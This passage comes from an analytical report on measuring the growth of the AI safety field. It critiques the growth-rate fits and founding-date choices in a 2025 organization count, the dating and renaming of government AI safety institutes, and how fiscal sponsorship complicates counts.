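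### The dip in 2025

The stock grew by only 8 percent in 2025, and one reader thought the end of the graph looked more like an S-curve than an exponential. An S-curve starts out like an exponential but flattens as it nears a ceiling. In its simplest form, with *r* for the initial growth rate and *K* for the ceiling,

growth rate = *r*(1 − *N*/*K*)

The growth rate is close to *r* while the stock is small and falls to zero at *K*. If AI safety were on such a curve, projecting the 24 percent rate forward would give numbers that were much too high.

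McAleese answered that the list was incomplete because it was only September, but the missing months explain only part of the shortfall. At the pace of the first nine months, the five foundings would have become about seven by December, increasing the number of organizations by 11 percent. Matching the curve's 24 percent growth would have taken 15 foundings.

Reporting delay probably explains much of the rest. A new group may have no website for months, and people compiling lists may not hear of it for a year or more. The 2022 list gives some idea of the delay because McAleese published it at the same time of year. It had six organizations founded in 2022, while the 2025 table has 14. If the 2025 cohort grows in the same proportion, its five organizations will become about 12. If we exclude additions that came from wider scope or changed dates, the 2022 cohort grew from six to ten, and the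 same growth would turn five into about eight.

McAleese's table also appears to be missing some startups. In a November 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, named six AI security startups that had launched that year: AISLE, Theorem, Virtue AI, Lucid Computing, TamperSec and Ulyssean. Only Virtue AI is in the table, which dates it to 2024. The other five probably belong there too, since AI security is one of the table's categories, and adding them would double the 2025 cohort from five to ten.

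If 2025 has 8 to 12 foundings, growth that year would be 13 to 20 percent. That is below the fitted rate but roughly what a steady 12 foundings a year would produce. On an S-curve, the number of foundings per year peaks when the stock of organizations reaches half the ceiling, then declines. 2024 had more foundings than any earlier year, so the only sign of a decline is the incomplete count for 2025.

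The 2024 cohort may grow a little too. The 2021 cohort was already at least nine months old when McAleese made the first list, which included four of the nine organizations now dated to that year. Four of the five additions were made because the scope widened, and only He He's group appears to have been discovered late. Delays in discovering organizations therefore seem to matter most in an organization's first year. The simplest precaution is to leave the newest cohort out of any fit. Doing so makes almost no difference here, since a fit to the technical organizations that ends in 2024 still gives growth of 24 percent a year.

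### A straight line with a growth rate

For the non-technical organizations, McAleese reported that a straight line fitted well and that it described growth of about 30 percent a year. Both can't be true. A straight line adds the same number of organizations each year, and that number is a shrinking share of a growing total. If the line is *N* = *a* + *bt*, growth over the following year is

*b* / (*a* + *bt*)

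which falls as *t* rises.

The published non-technical table has 45 rows, although the text gives 49. The best-fit straight line through its yearly totals rises by 2.8 organizations a year. Growth along that line falls from 33 percent between 2015 and 2016 to 8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The line's value for 2010 is about minus five organizations.

The 30 percent figure probably came from an exponential model. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the totals gives annual growth of 29 percent. The average annual growth rate between the first total (one organization in 2010) and the last (45 in 2025) is also 29 percent. McAleese may have meant a line fitted to the logarithms, since it is linear and has a constant growth rate.

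Even then, the rate depends heavily on the first few years, when the list had between one and three organizations. Going from one organization to two counts as 100 percent growth, and on a logarithmic scale it matters as much as going from 20 to 40. Starting both fits in 2014 reverses the ranking of the two fields:

| Organizations | Fit from 2010 | Fit from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 24% | 28% |
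| Non-technical | 29% | 21% |

Fitting an exponential to the non-technical totals from 2010 also gives annual growth of between 21 and 22 percent. In a given year, that curve is typically off by fewer than two organizations, while the straight line is off by more than four. An exponential therefore fits better, but with a lower growth rate than the published one. From 2022 to 2025 the two fields grew at similar rates, 19 percent a year for technical organizations and 22 percent for non-technical ones. The claim that governance and advocacy organizations have multiplied faster since 2010 depends mostly on there having been only one of them at the start.

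### Work that the count misses

The most serious criticism of the 2025 analysis came from the researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who pointed out the missing academics and Chinese groups. The researcher thought McAleese should present the result as the number of people working at AI safety organizations, which the researcher called useful but well below the number of people working on AI safety. The researcher also asked for the rules for what counted as AI safety, since some "responsible AI" initiatives might qualify.

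McAleese agreed that the post used people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the whole field. An AI researcher who splits their time between safety and other work would not be counted, for example, and McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people. McAleese said the lists were an attempt to find as many organizations as possible and that readers should suggest any that were missing. When another reader said that dozens were missing, McAleese replied that none of the organizations named had come up in the search and promised to work on adding them.

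Counting these organizations misstates the field's growth rate only if work outside them grows at a different pace. In a 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, McAleese guessed that the number of people working on AI safety in universities had grown faster than the number at new organizations linked to effective altruism. If so, a count of named organizations understates the field's growth, even if its dates are accurate.

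China presents the same problem. The non-technical table includes several Chinese organizations, such as Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, but the technical table has only Yang's group at Peking University. In July 2026, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, announced a 2026 edition of the group's report on Chinese AI safety, which would be a good place to look for missing technical groups. In October the newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. McAleese's technical table includes Meta's safety team, so a consistent list would also include ByteDance's.

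McAleese's two 2025 tables list 106 different active organizations, but other people's totals are higher. Two months later, in a comment on his own post, Kidd put the number of organizations promoting AI safety at about 150. This is a round number without a published list, and it probably includes more training programs and startups, so the difference is not growth. Kidd also wrote that the number of researchers in the field was rising by 25 percent a year. This is close to McAleese's rates but not fully independent of them, since Kidd had supplied some of McAleese's data on organizations.

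The mapping project that MATS paid for in spring 2026 may provide a better total. According to the *ai safety ecosystem research notes*, the project relied almost entirely on public information, and the contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in the year. The contractor also hoped that language models could keep such maps up to date automatically, which would shorten the reporting delay.

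## Choosing a founding date for nonprofits, university centers and startups

The growth rates in the previous section require one founding year for each organization. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a column for that year but no rule for choosing it. Most organizations take months or years to form, so choosing a different step in that process as the founding can move the date by several years.

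The process usually starts with an idea. The founders then raise their first money, register a legal entity, announce the organization, hire staff and produce something, such as a paper or a product. The order varies, and some organizations skip a step. A university center, for example, is normally part of its university and never registers separately. Each step leaves its own records:

| Step | Where to find the date | Common problem |
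|---|---|---|
| Idea | Interviews, anniversary posts | Founders recall it years later |
| First money | Grant pages, tax returns | Small early gifts often leave no public record |
| Legal registration | Company registers, tax-exemption rulings | Work may have started long before |
| Public announcement | Launch posts, press releases, web archives | The organization may still be only a plan |
| First staff | Job advertisements, team pages, pay in tax returns | An advertisement shows a plan to hire, not a hire |
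| First output | Dated papers, lectures, products | Founders may produce it before they have any staff |

The oldest archived copy of a website proves only that the site existed by that day, not that the organization had started work. The Center for AI Safety had a "Coming Soon" page in December 2021, but Timelines Wiki dates the start of its activity to July or August 2022. Apart Research's website was online by March 26, 2022, almost six months before the group's first post on LessWrong.

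Two of these dates matter most for a growth curve. The operating date, when the first staff begin work, is better for counting active organizations, but the announcement date, when the organization's creation becomes public, is much easier to find.

### Founding as a process

Researchers who count foundings usually treat each one as an event on a single day. Ruef (2005), in *Origins of Organizations*, calls this a "convenient fiction" and divides founding into five stages: forming a team, mobilizing resources, establishing a legal entity, hiring the first employee and starting operations. Ruef surveyed business school graduates who had tried to start a company between 1945 and 1999, and analyzed 591 of these attempts.

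The stages typically came in that order, with one exception: founders wrote business plans early but often obtained outside money much later. Only 64 percent of the ventures obtained any while getting started. The date of the first grant or investment can therefore be a poor guide to when work began.

Ventures backed by an existing organization were slower than independent ventures to form a founding team and to register, but they hired their first employee at 1.22 times the rate. The registration date may therefore work better as a founding date for a startup than for a project with a host organization, although Ruef studied only businesses.

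Ruef also notes that researchers tend to choose a different date for each kind of organization. Hannan and Freeman dated most new unions from the convention that wrote the charter, while studies of carmakers used the start of operations. A study of trade associations used the first appearance of a name, which suited groups that need few resources to exist. Dating AI safety organizations from their launch posts is much the same method, but it seems a poor fit for research groups, which can't do much without staff.

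*What Constitutes a New Nonprofit?* (Levine Daniel and Andersson, 2021) compares the founding, incorporation and tax-exemption dates of 4,215 American arts organizations that began in 2000 or later. On average, they incorporated 1.1 years after founding and received tax exemption 2.0 years after founding. Some incorporated in their founding year, while at least one took 14 years.

The year founders give for their organization's start does not consistently match any one recorded date. Levine Daniel and Andersson asked 242 people, most of them founders, what year their organization was "born". Of the answers, 38 percent matched the year of tax exemption, 20 percent the recorded founding year and 12 percent the year of incorporation. The other 31 percent matched none of the three.

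Levine Daniel and Andersson warn that researchers who define new organizations by formal milestones miss groups that are already at work. In their original sample, 221 organizations reported a founding year but neither incorporation nor tax exemption. They also cite a study of Indiana in which only 23 percent of nonprofits appeared in both the state's corporate records and the federal tax register. A researcher who relied on either register would miss many groups, including any that failed before registering.

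The average delays may not apply to AI safety organizations. A research group with a large grant probably has more reason to register quickly than a folk festival run by volunteers. But the order of the dates is likely to be similar, so tax records will tend to give late dates for AI safety nonprofits too.

### Where the sources disagree

The 2025 analysis and Timelines Wiki give the same year for at least 15 nongovernmental organizations, including DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture. They differ on the following five, mostly because they use different steps in the founding process:

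| Organization | 2025 analysis | Timelines Wiki | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | December 11, 2015 | Announced shortly before work began |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Around December 2015 | Announced before it opened |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | July 2013 | Proposed before it had a host |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Announced October 5, 2021, but "appears to have started in 2019" | Founders at work before the announcement |
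| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2018 | October–December 2017 | Began as a program at another institute |

A third list supports a different source in each of the first two cases. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) dates OpenAI to December 2015, in agreement with Timelines Wiki, and the Leverhulme Centre to October 2016, in agreement with the 2025 analysis. Belfield was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, so that date deserves some weight. According to Timelines Wiki, news articles from the time suggest that OpenAI launched after it was announced. Either 2015 or 2016 is therefore reasonable for OpenAI, depending on whether the list is meant to record the announcement or the launch.

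Shifting a founding date by three weeks can change yearly growth substantially. If OpenAI counts from 2015, the technical stock grows by 67 percent in 2016 instead of 100 percent. But moving OpenAI to 2015 and Redwood to 2019 leaves the long-run growth rate, fitted over 2010 to 2025, at 24 percent.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research center at Cambridge University that studies threats to human survival, including AI. Its founders are the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER (2021) marked its tenth anniversary in December 2021, counting from 2011, when Price and Tallinn discussed the idea in a taxi in Copenhagen.

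The public launch came on November 25, 2012, when the University of Cambridge announced that the three founders had come together "to propose a new centre". Hui (2012) reported that day in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* that the university planned to launch the center the following year. The announcement drew international press coverage, which makes 2012 an easy year to find and probably explains why it is in the 2025 analysis.

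CSER had no premises or long-term funding at that point, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post from about nine months later. By the time of the post, an existing Cambridge research center had agreed to host CSER, and Tallinn had given seed money. The post's author was to be acting manager while still working part-time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The post describes CSER's establishment as now "official", and its date is close to the July 2013 date on Timelines Wiki.

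The founders still needed money for research. In January 2013 they and their Oxford colleagues had applied to the European Research Council to fund a five-year program, and they expected to hire a full team in spring 2014 if they won the grant. CSER later reported that the application reached the final round but failed. Two new donors then joined Tallinn in paying for workshops, lectures and more fundraising.

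CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers on March 22, 2015. Another advertisement, CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, gave autumn 2015 as the starting date. The first researchers arrived that September (CSER, *About us*), two years and nine months after the public launch and about a year and a half later than the founders had hoped.

The funder's record, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, gives a slightly different date, listing a grant to Price from October 1, 2015, to September 30, 2018. CSER had advertised the earlier posts under a different project, so the grant page omits the seed money and the first researchers. CSER's first public lecture would be a poor substitute because the three founders presented it themselves, according to the South China Morning Post, so it is not evidence that the center had research staff.

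For a count of research organizations, September 2015 seems the best date for when CSER began operating. 2013 is defensible if a part-time manager counts as staff, but 2012 is only the year the center was announced. The 2025 analysis shows three people at CSER in 2012, when the center was still a proposal, because it projects current staff figures backward.

Dating CSER to 2015 instead of 2012 also raises the fitted growth rate for non-technical organizations from 29 to 31 percent a year, because CSER is one of only two organizations on the non-technical list in 2012.

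### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical safety research, started work before it announced itself. According to Timelines Wiki, two of its founders, Nate Thomas and Bill Zito, appear to have been working there since 2019. The oldest archived copy of its website is from September 22, 2021. When it announced itself on October 5, it had ten staff and was two months into its main research project. On October 7, MIRI's *October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) introduced it as a "new alignment research organization".

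Redwood's tax returns help narrow down when it began operating. The earliest return in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* covers 2021, when Redwood had revenue of $13.9 million and expenses of $2.3 million. Thomas, Zito and a third officer, Buck Shlegeris, each earned $56,250 that year and about $274,000 in 2022. Either Redwood paid them for only part of 2021 or their salaries were much lower at first.

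The lack of earlier returns is weak evidence that Redwood did not exist in 2019. American nonprofits with revenue below $50,000 can file a short electronic notice instead of a full return, and ProPublica's database omits those notices. Two founders could have run a registered nonprofit with almost no revenue for two years without appearing there. Incorporation papers would show when Redwood became a legal entity, but not when anyone began working full time.

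Redwood's operating date is best given as a range, from 2019 to early August 2021. If a list has room for only one year, 2021 is the safer choice because there is good evidence that Redwood had paid staff then. The 2025 analysis counts ten full-time equivalents at Redwood, so dating it to 2019 would add ten people to the estimates for 2019 and 2020, when it may have had only two.

### How gaps between dates affect the growth rate

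Suppose the stock of operating organizations, *N*(*t*), grows at a constant rate *g*. If a list records every organization *d* years late, the list's total in year *t* is the true total from *d* years earlier:

*N*(*t* − *d*) = *N*(*t*) / (1 + *g*)^*d*

A constant delay in recorded founding dates shifts the curve of total organizations later without changing its growth rate. If the total grows 24 percent a year, for example, a two-year delay makes every total 35 percent too low. The delay can vary between organizations, as long as the mix of short and long delays is the same in every cohort.

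A delay that changes over time does affect the growth rate. Suppose it changes steadily from *d*₀ to *d*₁ over *T* years. The list then spreads the same growth over *T* + *d*₁ − *d*₀ years, and the measured rate *g*′ is

1 + *g*′ = (1 + *g*)^(*T* / (*T* + *d*₁ − *d*₀))

The table shows this formula's results for ten years of growth at a true rate of 24 percent. A negative delay means the list records an organization before it starts operating.

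| Delay at the start | Delay at the end | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 24% |
| 2 years | None | 31% |
| None | 2 years | 20% |
| −1 year | 6 months | 21% |

The last row may be the closest to AI safety. CSER, OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre all seem to have announced themselves before they started work. Several later organizations, including Redwood, started work first. AI Safety Support had a website in May 2020 but announced itself that November, and Encultured AI, a video game startup, began in December 2021 and announced itself in August 2022. If this pattern is general, using announcement dates makes early organizations look older and recent ones look younger, which lowers the measured growth rate.

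Six organizations are too few to establish a trend, especially since four of them came to attention because the sources disagreed about them. Someone could test the trend by finding both dates for 20 or 30 organizations from different years.

### Foundings before and after ChatGPT

Errors of a year matter more when founding dates are used to explain why foundings rose. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and public interest in AI rose sharply afterward. According to the 2025 analysis, the growth of non-technical organizations accelerated around 2023, which could suggest that ChatGPT was the cause.

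The next table shows how the number of foundings changes if the listed years are off by one. It moves every technical organization's founding a year later, as if the list used announcements made before the work began, and every non-technical organization's founding a year earlier, as if the work began before the announcement.

| Year | Technical, as listed | Technical, one year later | Non-technical, as listed | Non-technical, one year earlier |
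|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 2023 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 11 |

The number of technical organizations founded per year tripled from three to nine in 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Even if every founding date were moved a year later, the jump would fall in 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT came out, so the rise probably still began before the release.

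The timing is less certain for non-technical organizations. By their listed dates, the number of foundings reached seven in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. If these organizations had started work a year earlier than listed, the seven foundings would move to 2022, and ChatGPT could not explain most of them. A one-year error is quite possible, since the study of arts nonprofits found an average gap of about a year between founding and incorporation.

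Exact announcement dates would only partly help in choosing a founding date, because a team may start work before it announces itself. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, announced its launch on May 30, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. If its team had already been working for more than six months, the organization would count as founded before the release.

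### Recording more than one date

A list of organizations should have separate columns for the announcement date, the operating date and, if there is one, the legal registration date. Each date needs source and precision fields like those in Naik's donations database. Where the evidence is incomplete, the list should give the earliest and latest possible dates. Redwood, for example, would have an announcement date of October 5, 2021, and an operating date between 2019 and August 2021.

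The list also needs a rule for what counts as operating. A research organization can reasonably be said to start operating when its first researcher starts work, who may be a founder doing research full time. This rule works for nonprofits, university centers and startups, even those that never registered. Advocacy groups would need a different rule, such as the start of the first campaign.

A researcher can use these columns to estimate the growth rate twice, once with the earliest possible dates and once with the latest. The choice of date hardly matters if the two estimates are close, but the researcher should report both if they differ.

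When only the year is known, the month and day should stay blank. Some databases and spreadsheets fill in January 1 automatically, which would make an organization founded in December 2022 appear to predate ChatGPT.

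## Government institutes: announced, opened and renamed

Government institutes are harder to date than nonprofits, university centers or startups. A minister may announce one months before it has a director, or create one by renaming an existing unit, and a later government may rename it again. The British institute has had four names since April 2023, and the American one has had three since November 2023. Counting each name as a separate organization would give seven institutes instead of two.

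*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the typical institute as a technical government body that works on the safety of advanced AI and has no power to regulate it. It mainly tests AI models, for example to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had such an institute or something close to it, but only the British, American and Japanese ones closely fitted this description.

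### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after large AI models that can serve many purposes. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

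The first three names all date from 2023, so the choice between them doesn't affect a list that records only years. It can change a monthly count, because April and November are seven months apart. Araujo and colleagues trace the British institute back to the April taskforce, but they date the origin of AI safety institutes in general to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced theirs.

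The best evidence for the operating date is a series of progress reports. The taskforce published its first on September 7, 2023, so it must have had staff by then. The third came out in February 2024 under the name of the AI Safety Institute. The numbering continued after the name changed, which suggests that the government considered the taskforce and the institute a single body. The operating date therefore lies between April and early September 2023, and a list that used the November launch would be at least two months late.

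### The American institute

The American institute was announced on November 1, 2023, according to *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. In its press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the US Department of Commerce said it would create the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

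The day after the announcement, NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium to develop ways of evaluating AI systems, and described the consortium as a core part of the new institute. But the institute had no director for 98 days after the announcement. Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates Elizabeth Kelly's appointment to February 7, 2024.

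The US Department of Commerce's bulletin on Kelly's appointment, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, uses both "will be established" and "was established" for the institute in one paragraph, which leaves it unclear whether the institute existed yet. Raimondo later appointed five more leaders, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. By October 2024 the institute had about a dozen staff.

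February 7, 2024, seems the best operating date because it is the first day the institute is known to have had its own leader. November 2023 is also defensible because NIST employees were already organizing the consortium then. If the list counts from the first full-time researcher, the date might be later than February.

The Trump administration has since renamed the institute. On May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a name that the institute never received. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anyone who updated a list from the Axios report would have had to correct it within a week.

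The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12, so the center was probably renamed in the two weeks after the order.

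Publication dates on web pages can be misleading. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is dated June 2, 2017, because NIST put the new title on its old page about AI. The page's record also shows a change on September 30, 2026, the day after Trump's order. A program that collected only publication dates would wrongly date NIST's work on "super intelligence" to 2017.

### Other institutes and the median gap

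The next table adds the other five jurisdictions in the survey by Araujo and colleagues. Where the evidence only sets a limit on a date, the table gives that limit.

| Institute | Announced | At work | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 2023 | By September 7, 2023 | New taskforce |
| United States | November 1, 2023 | February 7, 2024 | New unit within NIST |
| Japan | By February 2024 | By October 2024 | New institute under a government council |
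| European Union (AI Office) | By early 2024 | By July 2024 | New regulator |
| Canada | April 2024 | No public sign by August 2024 | New institute |
| Singapore (Digital Trust Centre) | May 2024 | Before the announcement | Existing center, funded in 2022 |
| France (AI Evaluation Center) | By October 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |

Singapore's government designated an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre, as the country's AI safety institute, so unlike most such institutes, it had staff before it was announced. The center's founding year is too early for a count of AI safety organizations, unless the center was already doing safety work. The designation date is better, although Araujo and colleagues could not tell how much the center's work had changed.

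The European AI Office poses a different problem, because it regulates the European Union's whole AI market and has one unit for AI safety. A list can include the office or only the unit. The unit's work is closer to that of the other institutes, but the office is easier to date and represents the European Union at the institutes' meetings.

China is even harder to classify. Araujo and colleagues left the Chinese AI Safety Network out of their seven because the government seemed little involved and they could not tell whether the network did any work its members would not have done anyway. The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose staff count is disputed, raises a similar doubt. Such bodies can have a clear announcement date but no date on which they began operating.

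Enough is known about four of the seven institutes to estimate roughly the gap between announcement and operation. The gap is zero for Singapore, 98 days (3.2 months) for the United States, and between zero and about five months for Britain. Canada's is probably more than four months, since the government announced the institute in April 2024 and there was no public sign of work by August.

The median of four values is the average of the middle two. If the British taskforce had staff on the day it was announced, the median gap is (0 + 3.2) / 2, or 1.6 months. If it had none until its first progress report, the median is about four months. The uncertainty about Canada hardly matters, because a longer Canadian gap would not change the median. South Korea, India and Australia announced or opened institutes after the survey, and including them could change the median considerably.

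A gap of a few months is short compared with the nearly three years that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk needed, but it still affects yearly counts when it runs past December 31. If governments announced institutes evenly through the year, a gap of 98 days would put about 27 percent of them in a later year under the operating rule. The American institute, announced in November, falls in a later year under that rule.

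### The count at the end of 2023

Two government institutes, the British and the American, existed at the end of 2023 under the announcement rule, but only the British one did under the operating rule, because the American institute still had no director.

The choice of counting rule also changes the measured growth. The table compares the end of 2023 with October 2024, when seven institutes had been announced and at least five were operating. It is unclear whether the other two, in Canada and France, were operating by then.

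| Rule | End of 2023 | October 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement date | 2 | 7 | 3.5 times |
| Operating date | 1 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 times |
| Operating date, with Singapore's center counted from 2022 | 2 | 5 to 7 | 2.5 to 3.5 times |

The number of institutes therefore grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 7 in ten months, depending on how a researcher counts one American appointment and one Singaporean center. A growth rate for government institutes alone means very little at this stage. These choices have little effect on the count for the whole field, because the technical list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* already had 49 organizations at the end of 2023, and adding or removing one institute changes that total by 2 percent.

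### How renamings change the figures

A change of name leaves the number of active institutes as it was. Its effect is on foundings and closures, and it depends on whether the list treats the renamed body as new. The British and American institutes have gone through five changes of name between them, which allow at least four treatments:

| Treatment | Foundings | Closures | Active at end of 2024 | Active now |
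|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each institute is one continuous body | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the 2025 renamings create new bodies | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every renaming creates a new body | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the current bodies appear, dated 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last treatment distorts a growth curve the most, because it removes both institutes from 2023 and 2024. The mistake is easy to make. Failure First's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST)*, an entry in a small directory, gives 2025 as the year of establishment, although it also mentions the earlier institute. Someone who copied only the year would count no American institute before 2025.

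Counting the 2025 renamings as closures would also mean that two of the seven institutes in the 2024 survey, or 29 percent, closed within a year. By comparison, the technical list lost three of its 49 organizations, or 6 percent, in 2024. A reader could easily conclude from the difference that governments were abandoning AI safety, but both renamed institutes were still testing models.

### Continuity or a new organization

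The argument for treating the British institute as one body begins with the government's own statements. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the 2025 renaming, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks.

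The institute's earlier work supports the ministers' suggestion that its course changed little, though they have an obvious reason to play down any change. Under its old name, it was already testing how useful models were for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, which are also the first examples in the press release.

Others saw the renaming as a change of mission. The same press release announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, would add a team on criminal misuse and would partner with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the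 institute's 2023 mandate.

The case for counting a renamed institute as a new organization is stronger in the United States. In 2023 the institute's planned tasks included reducing algorithmic discrimination, authenticating AI-generated content and supporting AI that preserves privacy, according to Akin Gump. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks, and none of these is among them. The new tasks include assessing rival countries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

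Lutnick also attacked the earlier approach, saying that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation. NIST's description of the institute as "re-established" in June 2025 also supports this reading.

Yet the center remains part of NIST, and its main job is still to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presents the change as the same core mission under a new name. The group wanted the institute to survive, so it had a reason to emphasize what stayed the same.

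The 2026 renaming is much easier to judge, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Recording a closure and a founding here would treat a change in vocabulary as a new organization.

It seems better to treat an institute as the same organization after each of the five name changes, because its main work of testing models continued each time. The 2025 American case is the least clear. Someone who gives more weight to the mandate than to the parent agency could reasonably count two organizations, as long as the list includes both and dates the older one to 2023.

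Hannan and Freeman faced a similar choice when they studied American unions, and they recorded how each union had begun. A list of institutes could likewise record former names, the date of each change and any change of mandate. A researcher interested in algorithmic discrimination could then drop the American institute from 2025 onward without recording it as closed.

### Mandates and budgets in 2026

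In April 2026 the government hired a director for the American center and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to a Reuters report citing the news website The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the center to report informally to a White House office. Critics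 feared political influence over the center's findings, while others hoped the center would get more attention and money.

If the center's leaders move and its testers stay at NIST, anyone compiling a list will have to decide whether the center has moved, split or only changed who it reports to. The center is listed because it tests models, so it would make sense to keep a single entry under NIST unless the White House group starts testing models itself.

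In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passes, the center will gain a legal founding date more than two years after it began work, like the arts groups that incorporated long after their first performance.

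The center also shows why a halt in one kind of publication is poor evidence that an institute has closed. It stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. But it is still producing guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft from the center about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI.

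Its budget has stayed at $10 million a year through both name changes. ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The older British figure of £100 million until 2030 would not cover two years at that rate, so either it was a first installment or the government has since added to it.

### The international network

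The institutes also have a network, which presents the same problems with dates and names. Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. This six-month gap is longer than the rough median for the institutes themselves. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and under that name it has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems.

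The British institute, the American center and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. A researcher who searched for current bodies called "AI safety institute" would miss all three and probably conclude that the field had shrunk.

A count of institutes should not list the international network of AI safety institutes separately, because its members are already counted. The network is more useful for checking which body represents each government. Araujo and colleagues expected Singapore to send its Digital Trust Centre to the first meeting and the European Union to send its AI Office, and neither body has "safety institute" in its name.

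## Fiscally sponsored projects, spin-offs and double counting

In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives money and employs staff for a project that has no charity of its own. This complicates counts of organizations, because several teams with their own names, leaders and donors can share one legal identity. The forecasting group Epoch AI and the model-testing group Apollo Research both began as sponsored projects.

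### How fiscal sponsorship works

After a project's founders sign an agreement with a sponsor, grants for the project go to the sponsor. Apollo Research, for example, asked its donors to pay Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, and then send an email earmarking the gift for Apollo.

The sponsor also employs the staff. According to the *FAQs* of Ashgro, a sponsor that focuses on AI safety, a project legally becomes one of Ashgro's own and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. The sponsor pays the salaries and bills and files the tax return. Convergence Analysis, an AI safety nonprofit that hosts a few outside teams, also checks that the teams spend the money on a charitable purpose.

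The sponsor takes a fee in exchange. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists fees that typically start at 14 percent for new projects, but the services can include recruitment, visas and event planning. The project avoids the work of setting up a charity and can take money from foundations that give only to charities. Ashgro recommends sponsorship for projects that are small or possibly temporary, which are also the ones a list is most likely to miss.

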